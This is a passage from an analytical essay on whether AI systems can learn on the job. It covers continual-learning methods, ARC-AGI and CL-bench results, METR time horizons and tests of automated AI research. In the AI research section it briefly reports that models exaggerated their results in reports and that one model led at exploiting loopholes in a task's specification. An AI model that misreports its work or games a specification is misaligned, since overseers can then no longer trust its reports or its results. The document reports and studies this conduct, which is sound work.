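The new method therefore looks for starting weights that let the network learn well from the text it later processes. In a small demonstration, updating an ordinarily trained network as it processed text helped only slightly, but a network trained with the new method did almost as well as one with full attention.

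At 3 billion weights, the system predicted books slightly better than a transformer with full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens. At that length it was also 2.7 times faster, because it doesn't compare each token with all the earlier ones. But it could hardly recall exact details when the researchers hid a short code in a long text and asked for it.

| Text length | Chance that the code is in the last 8,000 tokens | Found by the new system | Found with full attention |
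|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 50% | 46% | 100% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 24% | 100% |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 13% | 100% |
| 128,000 | 6.25% | 6% | 99% |

The second column assumes that the code's position is random. The system's success rate closely matches that column, so the system apparently found the code only when ordinary attention could still reach it. The changing weights stored information that helps predict the next words, but almost no exact strings. An assistant built this way might learn a company's programming style but forget that nobody may restart a certain server on a Friday. A searchable file of notes would make up for this weakness.

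Newer versions make the method easier to adopt. In *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), all layers share one changing memory, which speeds up training. *Select-TTT* (2026) adds weights that change during use to an existing pretrained model, Qwen3-4B, so a company might not have to train a new model from scratch.

### Updating the whole model

Changing all the weights during use gives a model the most capacity to learn new skills, but also the greatest risk of catastrophic forgetting. If a company trains a model only on insurance claims, for instance, the model's French can get worse without the training results showing it.

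The training method makes a large difference to how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) taught Llama and Qwen models to follow instructions, answer general questions and do arithmetic. As in the transfer experiments, RL damaged other skills less than SFT did, and it taught the new task at least as well. Chen and colleagues traced the reduced damage to the fact that RL trains on the model's own answers, called on-policy data.

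*RL's Razor* (2025) supports this account. It found that forgetting depended on how far training had shifted the model's probabilities for its answers on the new task, as measured by KL divergence. Learning from failed attempts did not explain RL's advantage, because methods that used the model's own answers shifted it less whether or not they included failures. The method in *Learning, Fast and Slow* reduces the shift further by putting task-specific lessons in the context, which leaves less for the weights to learn. This method needed up to three times fewer samples than RL alone, and its KL divergence was up to 70% smaller.

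Rehearsal is the older remedy for forgetting. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on a series of tasks, mixing the models' own answers to earlier tasks into the training data for later ones. In the hardest case, ordinary training lowered scores on earlier tasks by an average of 13.9 points. The drop was 0.65 points with a replay budget of 10% and 2.3 points with a budget of 1%.

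These percentages affect how much training a model needs. If a model trains on new material every week for six months, it needs 26 weeks' worth of training without repetition, about 59 if it repeats a tenth of all the earlier material each time, and 351 if it repeats all of it.

Rehearsal reduces forgetting, but learning in small steps still works less well than learning everything together. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) found that rehearsal raised what a model retained of its first task after five later updates from 19.3% to 84.8%. However, the model recalled only 31% of 3,000 facts studied in sequence, compared with 61% after training on all of them at once.

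Sparse memory fine-tuning limits forgetting by changing fewer weights. The network gets a large table of memory slots, and each update changes only the slots that the new material uses most. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) reports that this taught new facts with much less forgetting than LoRA or full training. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, reimplemented the method on a model with half a billion weights. Its score on medical exam questions rose by 2.5 points, and its scores on two tests of older abilities changed by about a point or less. LoRA and full training raised the medical score more but also caused more forgetting, so the sparse method may forget less partly because it learns less.

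Preventing forgetting may not be enough either. In *The Cell Must Go On*, Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues (2026) tested small learning programs in a game that never resets, where a cell eats smaller cells and avoids larger ones. As the cell grows, it moves more slowly and sees more of the arena. In the harder settings, the performance of programs that had learned to play well collapsed over time once the researchers stopped them from learning. This fits Sutton and Javed's big world hypothesis. But three methods designed for continual learning also did badly at the full game, so letting a system keep learning didn't solve the problem.

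Frequent updates already work for narrow products. According to Lawfare, Cursor updates the code-suggestion model in its editor several times a day, though as of early 2026 no AI lab had released a general model that updates itself through everyday use. Safety is one reason for caution. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* warns that updates could overwrite the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because that training is stored in the same weights that the updates change.

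A company could instead retrain its model every month on successful work sessions. The essay *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* objects that this improves only general knowledge of how the world works and leaves out the current state of a particular job, such as which customer is still waiting for a reply. This is a fair objection to monthly training alone, but notes could supply the missing state.

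### Would six months fit in a context window?

The suggestion that Patel describes, of giving a model a new employee's first six months in its context, is open to a rough check. Twenty-six weeks of 40 hours, less some holidays, come to about 1,000 hours of work. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words heard or read per hour, and 1.33 tokens per word:

1,000 × 2,000 × 1.33 ≈ 2.7 million tokens

An AI agent's own record would be longer, because it includes files, error messages and written reasoning. In Belcak and colleagues' tests, a typical bug fix took 18,000 to 32,000 tokens. If each fix counts as an hour's work, 1,000 hours would take 18 million to 32 million tokens. Patel's estimate, which covers all the senses, implies 100,000 to 1 million tokens an hour.

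| What the context holds | Tokens for six months | Million-token windows needed |
|---|---|---|
| Words heard and read | 2.7 million | 3 |
| Complete record of an agent's tasks | 18–32 million | 18–32 |
| Everything seen, heard and felt | 100 million to 1 billion | 100–1,000 |

The words alone would almost fit in Gemini 1.5 Pro's old window of 2 million tokens. At Llama 3.1 70B's storage per token, they would need nearly 900 gigabytes per user. Reading 32 million tokens with full attention would take about 1,000 times as many comparisons as reading one million. So the claim is nearly true for conversations and documents but far from true for a full record.

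However, an assistant doesn't need most of that record. If it wrote 75 words of notes for every hour of work, six months of notes would come to 100,000 tokens, and it could search the full record for anything else. Notes and search would be enough for the billing system and the Friday rule, but are less likely to be enough for skills that people can't easily put into words, such as a sales manager's sense of which customers are about to leave.

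### How the remedies compare at equal computing

A fair comparison would give each remedy and a plain model the same amount of computing power. Few of the experiments do this, but most provide enough detail to tell which had the advantage.

| Remedy | What it changes | Result against the simpler method | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training texts | Training | No separate measurement | Grows steeply with length |
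| Summaries | Software around the model | −3.7 to +5.6 points | 2.2 to 8.8 times cheaper |
| Recursive calls, newest test | Software around the model | −6.5 points | About 5 times dearer |
| RL on a LoRA, added to past attempts in context | Training during use | +2.2 points | More, amount not equalised |
| Learning while reading (Tandon and colleagues) | Architecture and training | Slightly better prediction, almost no exact recall beyond 8,000 tokens | 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens |
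| Weight updates in sequence, with rehearsal | Training during use | About half the recall of training on everything at once | Not equalised |

Summaries have the clearest advantage, preserving nearly all of the performance for less than half the cost. A company could spend the savings on a second attempt. Summaries need no new architecture, and better training should improve them further. Recursion is worth paying for when a task requires many separate comparisons, but it can waste a lot of money on other tasks. Learning while reading offers the strongest case for a new design, because it uses the same amount of compute per token however long the text is.

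Baseten argues that continual learning can't be separated from specialisation, because remembering gets harder as the range of things a system has to remember grows. If so, no single set of weights could learn every company's business. But one base model with a separate memory for each company could still learn to do any of their jobs, which is the kind of generality that matters here.

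## Tests on unfamiliar tasks

A separate memory for each company is useful only if the model can learn something new to put in it. To test this, researchers need tasks where earlier practice helps little, because a model that does well on a familiar task may just be recalling its training. Greg Kamradt, who leads the nonprofit ARC Prize, made this point about the video game Pokémon at the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2025. Claude's exploration of the game was impressive, but its training data already contained material about Pokémon, so nobody could tell which moves it had worked out and which it had read about.

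Test makers can invent rules that exist nowhere else, keep the test questions secret, and limit the useful background knowledge to what everyone knows. They still can't remove everything a model learned in training, just as Dubey and colleagues couldn't make their players forget that things fall.

### Puzzles with a hidden rule

The best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI, which Chollet published in 2019 alongside his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. Each puzzle shows usually three to five pairs of small coloured grids, in which some rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new grid and has two attempts to produce the grid that should follow from it, which must match the correct answer exactly. In one puzzle, the solver must cut a chequered pattern out of its grey background. In another, red lines act as mirrors, and the solver must draw the reflections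 of the blue shapes beside them. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

ARC Prize gives the human score as 100%, but that is a score for groups. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the hidden puzzles of the first version, and together they solved all of them, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Individuals from the general public score lower. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 77% for online workers on the first version's public puzzles, and 60% for testers on the harder second version.

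Language models scored poorly for years. In a statement that Willison (2024) quotes, Chollet gave scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Even the much larger GPT-4.5 reached only about 10%, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. But in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet said o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that no earlier GPT model had shown.

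ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its puzzles take several steps, each depending on the one before, and some rules change with the context. ARC Prize (2025) reported scores of 0% for ordinary language models and single-digit percentages for reasoning models. Vahdati and colleagues surveyed 82 approaches up to February 2026 and found that every type of system scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on the first version. They concluded that all of them had a fundamental weakness in combining rules.

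That conclusion did not last long, because systems of broadly the current kind overcame the weakness, whatever it was, within months. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Entries in the 2026 competition had to run offline on limited hardware. The press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's winning system solved 91.25% using open-source AI. The previous year's winner had solved 24%.

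### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, and nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. In one maze game, the player has to discover that there are guards and that some patrol.

The score also depends on how much experience the player needs. For each level, it is:

score = (actions a person needed ÷ actions the AI needed)², up to a maximum of 1

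The score squares the ratio of the person's actions to the AI's, so an AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the person was the second-best of ten first-time players, a demanding standard. The best frontier model at launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.37%. It was clearly very bad at the games, though because of the squaring, its score does not mean it was 270 times worse than a person.

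ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from two later models that also scored below 0.5%. In one common failure, a model correctly identified the immediate effect of an action but drew the wrong conclusion from it about how the whole game worked. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
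|---|---|---|---|
| Released | November 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Find a rule from examples | Find and combine several rules | Learn a game by playing it |
| Early score of leading models | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | Single digits | 0.37% |
| Best score by November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Time until a model passed 90% | About 6 years | At most 16 months | Just over 5 months |

Part of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores came from changes in the software around the models. ARC Prize's original set-up discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed older actions from the model's context. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), when GPT-5.6 Sol could keep its reasoning and compress old material, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and it produced a sixth as many tokens.

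ARC Prize now reports scores from two set-ups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other uses the provider's own memory functions and produced the scores near 100%. Standard scores are much lower, with GPT-6 Astra at 62.7%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives newer standard scores of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Gemini 4 Argon.

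Chollet considers the memory functions fair if every customer can use them and the provider did not develop them for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. An employer would presumably use them too. The functions don't change the model's weights, so the results support the idea that summaries and saved reasoning can provide much of the benefit of learning, at least over the length of a game.

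Astra needed little practice, which is the most important result for the debate. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares it with the median player who completed each level. Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote down the rules and its plans in a shorthand it had made up. When researchers let it run code, it built separate tools for each game, such as a maze solver and a program to predict patrols.

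By contrast, the reinforcement learning program that Dubey and colleagues tested needed far more practice than people did. Astra had the advantages of enormous pretraining and unlimited time to think between moves, since thinking doesn't count as an action. Still, its result shows that systems with frozen weights don't always need more experience of a new task than people do.

### The price of solving a puzzle

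Vahdati and colleagues report that the cost per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1 fell 390-fold in one year, from $4,500 for o3 to about $12 for GPT-5.2 Pro. Both models scored around 90%. They add that the fall came mostly from running fewer attempts in parallel, so it overstates how much more efficient the models became.

The smaller o3 run is a better starting point. If cost is proportional to computing, that run cost about $4,500 ÷ 172 = $26 per puzzle, and it solved 75.7%. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro had only about halved that cost, though it scored 15 points higher. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 93% in early 2026 at $1.88 per puzzle, about one-fourteenth the cost of the smaller o3 run, which is still a rapid fall.

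The price per puzzle covers running a finished model but not training it. The efficiency view is right only if each further skill costs less to train. A company could spend $100 million training its model to solve grid puzzles, and the price per puzzle would fall without including that expense.

New kinds of task are also expensive at first. Astra's run on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games cost $18,817. Even if the run had included all 135 games, it would have cost $139 per game. Human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it.

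### Practice for the test, and eyesight

A common objection is that AI companies train their models for this particular format. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles, and there are signs of similar training in later models. ARC puzzles normally reach a model as grids of digits, yet models have used the correct colours for the digits without being told them, according to *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of ARC Prize's analysis. A model that has seen enough puzzles to know the colours has probably also learned which kinds of rule the puzzle designers like.

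A system can score highly on an ARC-AGI test with almost no generality. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights, trained only on ARC data. Training and testing it took about four hours on one chip. It solved 76% of the first version's public puzzles, about the same as o3's score on the hidden ones, but only 17% of the second version's. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program with no neural network that solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a small fraction of a cent each. Neither system could do an ordinary task such as writing an email. A frontier model that also writes software and proves theorems is obviously more general.

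Models that do well on the puzzles can still do badly on the games. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small, a model from the start-up Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown a similar pattern in July. Some of the difference may come from the memory set-up. But if companies had to train models separately for the games, that would suggest skills transfer poorly between two kinds of test that the same organisation designed to measure the same ability.

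The games are also ideal for RLVR, since they restart instantly and a program keeps the score. A company could have an AI write thousands of similar games. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's progress to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. That description fits both general improvement and a lot of practice on games.

Another objection is that the puzzles test vision. A person looking at a 30-by-30 grid sees a square with a gap in it, while a model that receives 900 digits has to work out which are neighbours. Cognizant's small network did well partly because its design preserved the two-dimensional layout. According to ARC Prize, one of the winning open-source teams on ARC-AGI-3 attributed its gains to better base models and the ability to use images.

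The Decoder cites a test with Duke University as evidence against this objection. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which researchers had written special software, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. It could apparently perceive this type of game well enough to get the high score, though the software may have handled some of the perception. Poor vision probably explains part of the low early scores, and some of the later rise probably came from reading the grids better. If so, models were better at reasoning in 2024 than their scores suggested, and their reasoning has improved less since then than the rise in scores suggests.

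### New facts and rules in a document

ARC's tasks contain no words, but most things people learn at work involve them. CL-bench, from Tencent and Fudan University, tests whether a model can learn from a document containing knowledge it can't have seen before. Its 1,899 tasks cover subjects such as invented legal systems, new financial instruments and the rules of made-up games, according to Epoch AI's *CL-bench*. The model has to apply the material, not just find the right sentence in it.

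When the benchmark appeared, the ten models tested solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. GPT-5.1 is several generations old, so these scores are weak evidence of what current frontier models can do. Still, they are far below GPT-5.2's near-perfect score on the simpler in-context learning tests in ATLAS. Applying an unfamiliar legal code is much closer to what a new employee does than those tests are.

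The grading may make the answers look worse than they are. Experts wrote 31,607 criteria, or about 17 per task. If an answer must meet every criterion for its task, a model that meets each one 92% of the time will pass only about a quarter of the tasks. That failure rate would still be a serious problem in a law firm, but it would suggest that the model learns unreliably rather than not at all.

A related test, CL-bench Life, has 405 tasks based on messages, scattered notes and records of people's activities. The best models solved about 14–22% of them, and models failed mainly because they misused the context, according to Machine Heart's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?*. Another related test, *CLBench-V*, adds pictures. The best of six models scored 0.28 out of 1 on it, though the six did not represent the most advanced models of late 2026.

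Epoch AI has also tested whether AI learns from repeated attempts at a complex board game. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI struggled to improve with experience. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 came two months later, and a newer model might do better at the board game too. But ARC's games are short, with simple, fixed rules. A model that learns such a game in a few dozen moves may still fail to improve over many long matches, where it is harder to tell which decision caused a defeat.

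### A score of zero for long-term memory

None of these tests requires the model to remember anything afterwards. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, treats lasting memory as a separate requirement. The paper defines AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities, based on a standard theory of human intelligence, with each worth 10 points out of 100. GPT-5 scored 57, up from 27 for GPT-4, but both got zero for long-term memory storage.

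That category covers whether a system can link new facts, remember the gist of something, and remember exact words after the session in which it encountered them. Hendrycks and colleagues count the context window as working memory, a different category, and regard very long contexts as a way of compensating for the missing ability. ChatGPT could already save notes about its users at the time, but this earned no points either. The zero therefore partly reflects a decision about what counts as the model's own memory.

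The zero was still a fair description of a model's weights in early 2026, since general models did not yet learn from everyday use. It is too harsh for a complete product, because an assistant that writes down the rule about Friday restarts and finds it again in March has stored something, wherever the file is kept.

A total score can also hide how much a missing ability matters. A system that couldn't retain what it learned from one day to the next would still score 90 if it had full marks in the other nine categories. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such a system to a person with amnesia.

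### Inventing a training method

Perhaps AI models will work out how to supply the missing ability, so AI companies won't need to know how. This argument starts from how much AI research models already do. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 455* that most people he meets at frontier labs now write code entirely through AI, and concludes that AI has automated a major part of AI research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI has had GPT-5.6 Sol carry out the later training of a smaller model from fairly vague instructions, and Anthropic says Claude can handle the incremental work between major changes of approach.

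The break view, however, predicts a need for one of those major changes. Epoch AI tested something closer to this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). The task was to invent a better training method, and the standard of comparison was a method that people had recently invented and that the models had not seen. The models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. Their score was the share of the human method's improvement that they achieved:

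share = (result with the AI's method − starting result) ÷ (result with the human method − starting result)

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a test score from 40 to 60, GPT-5.6 Sol would have raised it to 43 and Claude Fable 5 to 40.4. Both models also wrote reports that made their results sound better than they were. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew about the human method. Because they knew about it, their results were not a clean test of invention.

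Research evaluations by CRUX, a project at Princeton, support the same conclusion. According to MINT Research, researchers who had worked on the same questions as the AI agents graded the agents' papers and rejected them. Models appear to do much better when the goal is narrow and easy to measure. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* tested whether models could speed up the training of a small image classifier. According to its title, Claude Fable 5 led both at the task and at exploiting loopholes in how researchers had specified it.

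Epoch AI's comparison was also somewhat unfair to the models. It compared them with a method that had succeeded, while many human researchers had presumably spent the same months on ideas that failed. A typical researcher with the same budget might also have achieved 2%. If a model has a 1% chance of finding a good method in each attempt, 300 independent attempts give it a 95% chance of finding one. At $5,000 each, the attempts would cost $1.5 million, which is very little for an AI company.

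But the attempts would not be independent, because copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas. Someone must also recognise the successful attempt, which is harder if the other 299 reports are exaggerated. Small experiments may be misleading, since some methods, like the transformer, show their full benefit only at large scale. A realistic test of a method for learning over months would also take months.

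### Could AI still find the missing piece?

Patel made a more basic objection in December 2025. He found it implausible that automated researchers without a child's basic learning abilities could work out the algorithm for general intelligence, a problem people had worked on for most of a century. He compared this to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume.

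Recent proofs in mathematics have weakened this objection. Faisal notes that ARC Prize's review of 2026 cited OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. People had worked on both problems for generations, so a system evidently doesn't have to learn as a child does to solve problems that people couldn't. However, mathematicians can state exactly what a proof must establish, and a computer can check it. Nobody has defined "learns on the job like a person" as exactly, and checking a candidate system requires expensive training runs.

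There is also evidence that AI development is speeding up. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The estimate is uncertain, and redactions in the published study prevent outsiders from checking all the evidence. Models can also improve faster because a company has more computing power or better data.

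Even a true doubling of research speed would not show that AI was inventing anything. Suppose a project takes ten months, three to find the right idea and seven for programming and experiments. If AI made the programming and experiments 3.5 times faster, the project would take 3 + 2 = 5 months, half as long as before, although people still supplied every idea. If AI made them instantaneous, the project would still take three months, so the overall speedup could not exceed about 3.3-fold.

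Faster search still matters for generality even when people do the thinking, because they can try more ideas. A breakthrough that would have taken ten years might take five. Epoch AI's result is good evidence that the models of mid-2026 could not replace the inventors, but it is weak evidence about models a year later, since scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in less than a year.

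### Rising scores and secret training data

A high score can disprove a claim that something is impossible, whatever the training data contained. Astra's 99.9% shows that a network with frozen weights can learn a new game in fewer moves than a person. But we can't use the score to predict what the next unfamiliar skill will cost without knowing how much similar practice OpenAI paid for. The score is strong evidence of broad transfer if OpenAI used no artificial games in training, but if it used ten thousand, the score is a success for the industrial method of adding skills one at a time.

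Testing only models finished before a new benchmark appeared would remove most targeted practice. Frontier models tested this way did very badly on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. But the designers looked for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, so the first scores were bound to be low. Early scores on such a benchmark therefore understate how general a model is. Later scores may overstate it because of targeted practice.

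ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, so it too will test for things that existing models can't do. To get a fairer sample, someone would need to collect unfamiliar tasks without first checking how well any model does on them, give them once to models whose training had already ended, and repeat this every few months with different kinds of task. If those first scores kept rising, that would be evidence for the efficiency view, and no company could have produced it by practising for the test.

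## What frontier systems do in practice

A series of fresh tests on unfamiliar tasks would take years to build up, but METR has already measured the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, for models going back to 2019. These tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, where AI companies train their models hardest. That makes them a poor test of breadth, but they show how fast ability grows where training has gone well. Internal figures from OpenAI and Google show how much of that ability carries over to ordinary work.

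### Measuring a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can, and for most tasks it uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

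chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (length ÷ *h*)^*k*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *k* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the AI usually finishes several times faster.

A long task must also be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried.

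A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. If failures came only from the same small risk of error at every step, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% one, or an hour and a half. The larger gap suggests that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. GPT-5's results fit this explanation. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

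### A steady rate and an uncertain number of hours

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its update of 20 November 2026 because the old set could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The best public models reached 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers.

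The number of hours is much less certain than the rate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an error range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines another source of error, the human time for each task. METR treats this time as exactly known, though it may be an estimate or come from very few attempts, and it excludes people who failed the task.

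Including the uncertainty in human times widened the error ranges by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. If METR's human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ in speed, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, so 27 hours would become 12 or 62.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every horizon is 2.3 times too long, the doubling time stays the same. Only an error that varies with task length can change it. Such an error could arise if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises and that the available data could not rule out. Those people would have finished sooner, making the longest tasks look shorter than they are, so AI would be improving even faster than METR estimated.

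### What steady growth would mean

On the efficiency view, the tasks that AI systems can complete should keep getting longer as training improves, reaching weeks and then months. But on the break view, this growth should slow once tasks become too long for a system that can't learn as it works, unless someone adds that ability.

At METR's rate, models would need about ten more months to go from 27-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month, or 170 hours. They would reach 1,000 hours, or about six months of work, in mid-2028. A person who joined a project knowing nothing about it would learn a great deal in six months, so a model that completed a task of that length would also need to learn, or have a good substitute for learning.

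The tasks measured so far are still short enough for other methods. At the earlier rough rate of 18,000 to 32,000 tokens per hour of work, the 27-hour record is 490,000 to 860,000 tokens, which fits in a million-token context window. Two more doublings would bring it to between 2 million and 3.5 million tokens, too many for that window. Summaries and searchable files might still work at that length, but the past trend is weak evidence that they will, because it comes from tasks that needed them much less.

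### Changes hidden inside the curve

A smooth curve also doesn't show that one kind of system produced all of it. METR's measurements span at least one major change in training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of AI progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since.

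Someone who said in 2023 that language models needed a new way of learning could fairly claim that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) was it. Supporters of the efficiency view can reply that RLVR kept the transformer and built on ordinary pretraining. The growth rate is the same under either description. Epoch AI also cautions that progress may have sped up less on tasks without easily checked answers.

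Outsiders would find a change of architecture harder to detect because the leading companies keep their designs secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A better network design would be that kind of information, but the redactions are not evidence that Anthropic has one.

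A secret change might still alter the curve. A one-off improvement would raise every later model by the same factor, leaving the growth rate unchanged, while an innovation whose benefits grew with computing would make the curve steeper. TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's public models could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, but that its unreleased models show a lasting increase in speed. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.)

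Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a research breakthrough may have started Anthropic's speed-up but can't explain why it lasted. This reasoning works for a one-off improvement, but it is weaker for something like the change from LSTMs to transformers, whose savings grew as companies bought more computing. A new architecture like that could keep progress fast for years.

Smaller changes would probably go unnoticed. A new design that doubled every model's horizon overnight would equal 3.6 months of normal progress, but the error range for Claude Opus 4.6 alone covers nearly four doublings.

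In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus attributes much of the recent improvement to code interpreters, checking programs and the software that runs the models, all of which are outside the network. He counts this improvement as a success for systems that combine neural networks with symbolic tools. The ARC-AGI-3 results partly support him, since better memory software greatly raised a model's score. These results weaken the case for scaling alone, but supporters of the efficiency view can accept them because such software is cheap to add and needs no new network.

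### Tasks without a quick check

METR's standard tasks come with clear instructions, and a program can score the results. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes other ways that METR said the tasks differ from real work: they involve no other people or AI agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of office workers.

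As AI has improved on tidy software tasks, programmers have also come to use it heavily in real work. But METR acknowledges that its test tasks are cleaner than most jobs. It found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score.

The November update therefore included tasks that need judgement and give no quick feedback. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

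Designing a test is hard to practise. A designer must pick a question worth answering and foresee how a model might cheat, and may wait months to find out whether the results helped anyone. Models have still improved at it. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". This fits poorly with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can clear the bar without being useful.

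The improvement is evidence that progress can continue on tasks that can't be checked automatically. If Anthropic never trained its models to design tests, the skill may have transferred from training on other tasks. Alternatively, Anthropic may have paid experts to write examples and rubrics, in which case the improvement would show only that companies can also buy training for judgement, at an unknown price. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

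### Real work inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published estimates of how often its AI agents complete research tasks that its own staff give them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports these success rates:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

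A curve like METR's, drawn through the two points for each month, gives a rough time horizon for this work. If 2.8 and 5.7 hours stand for the two ranges of length, the results are:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

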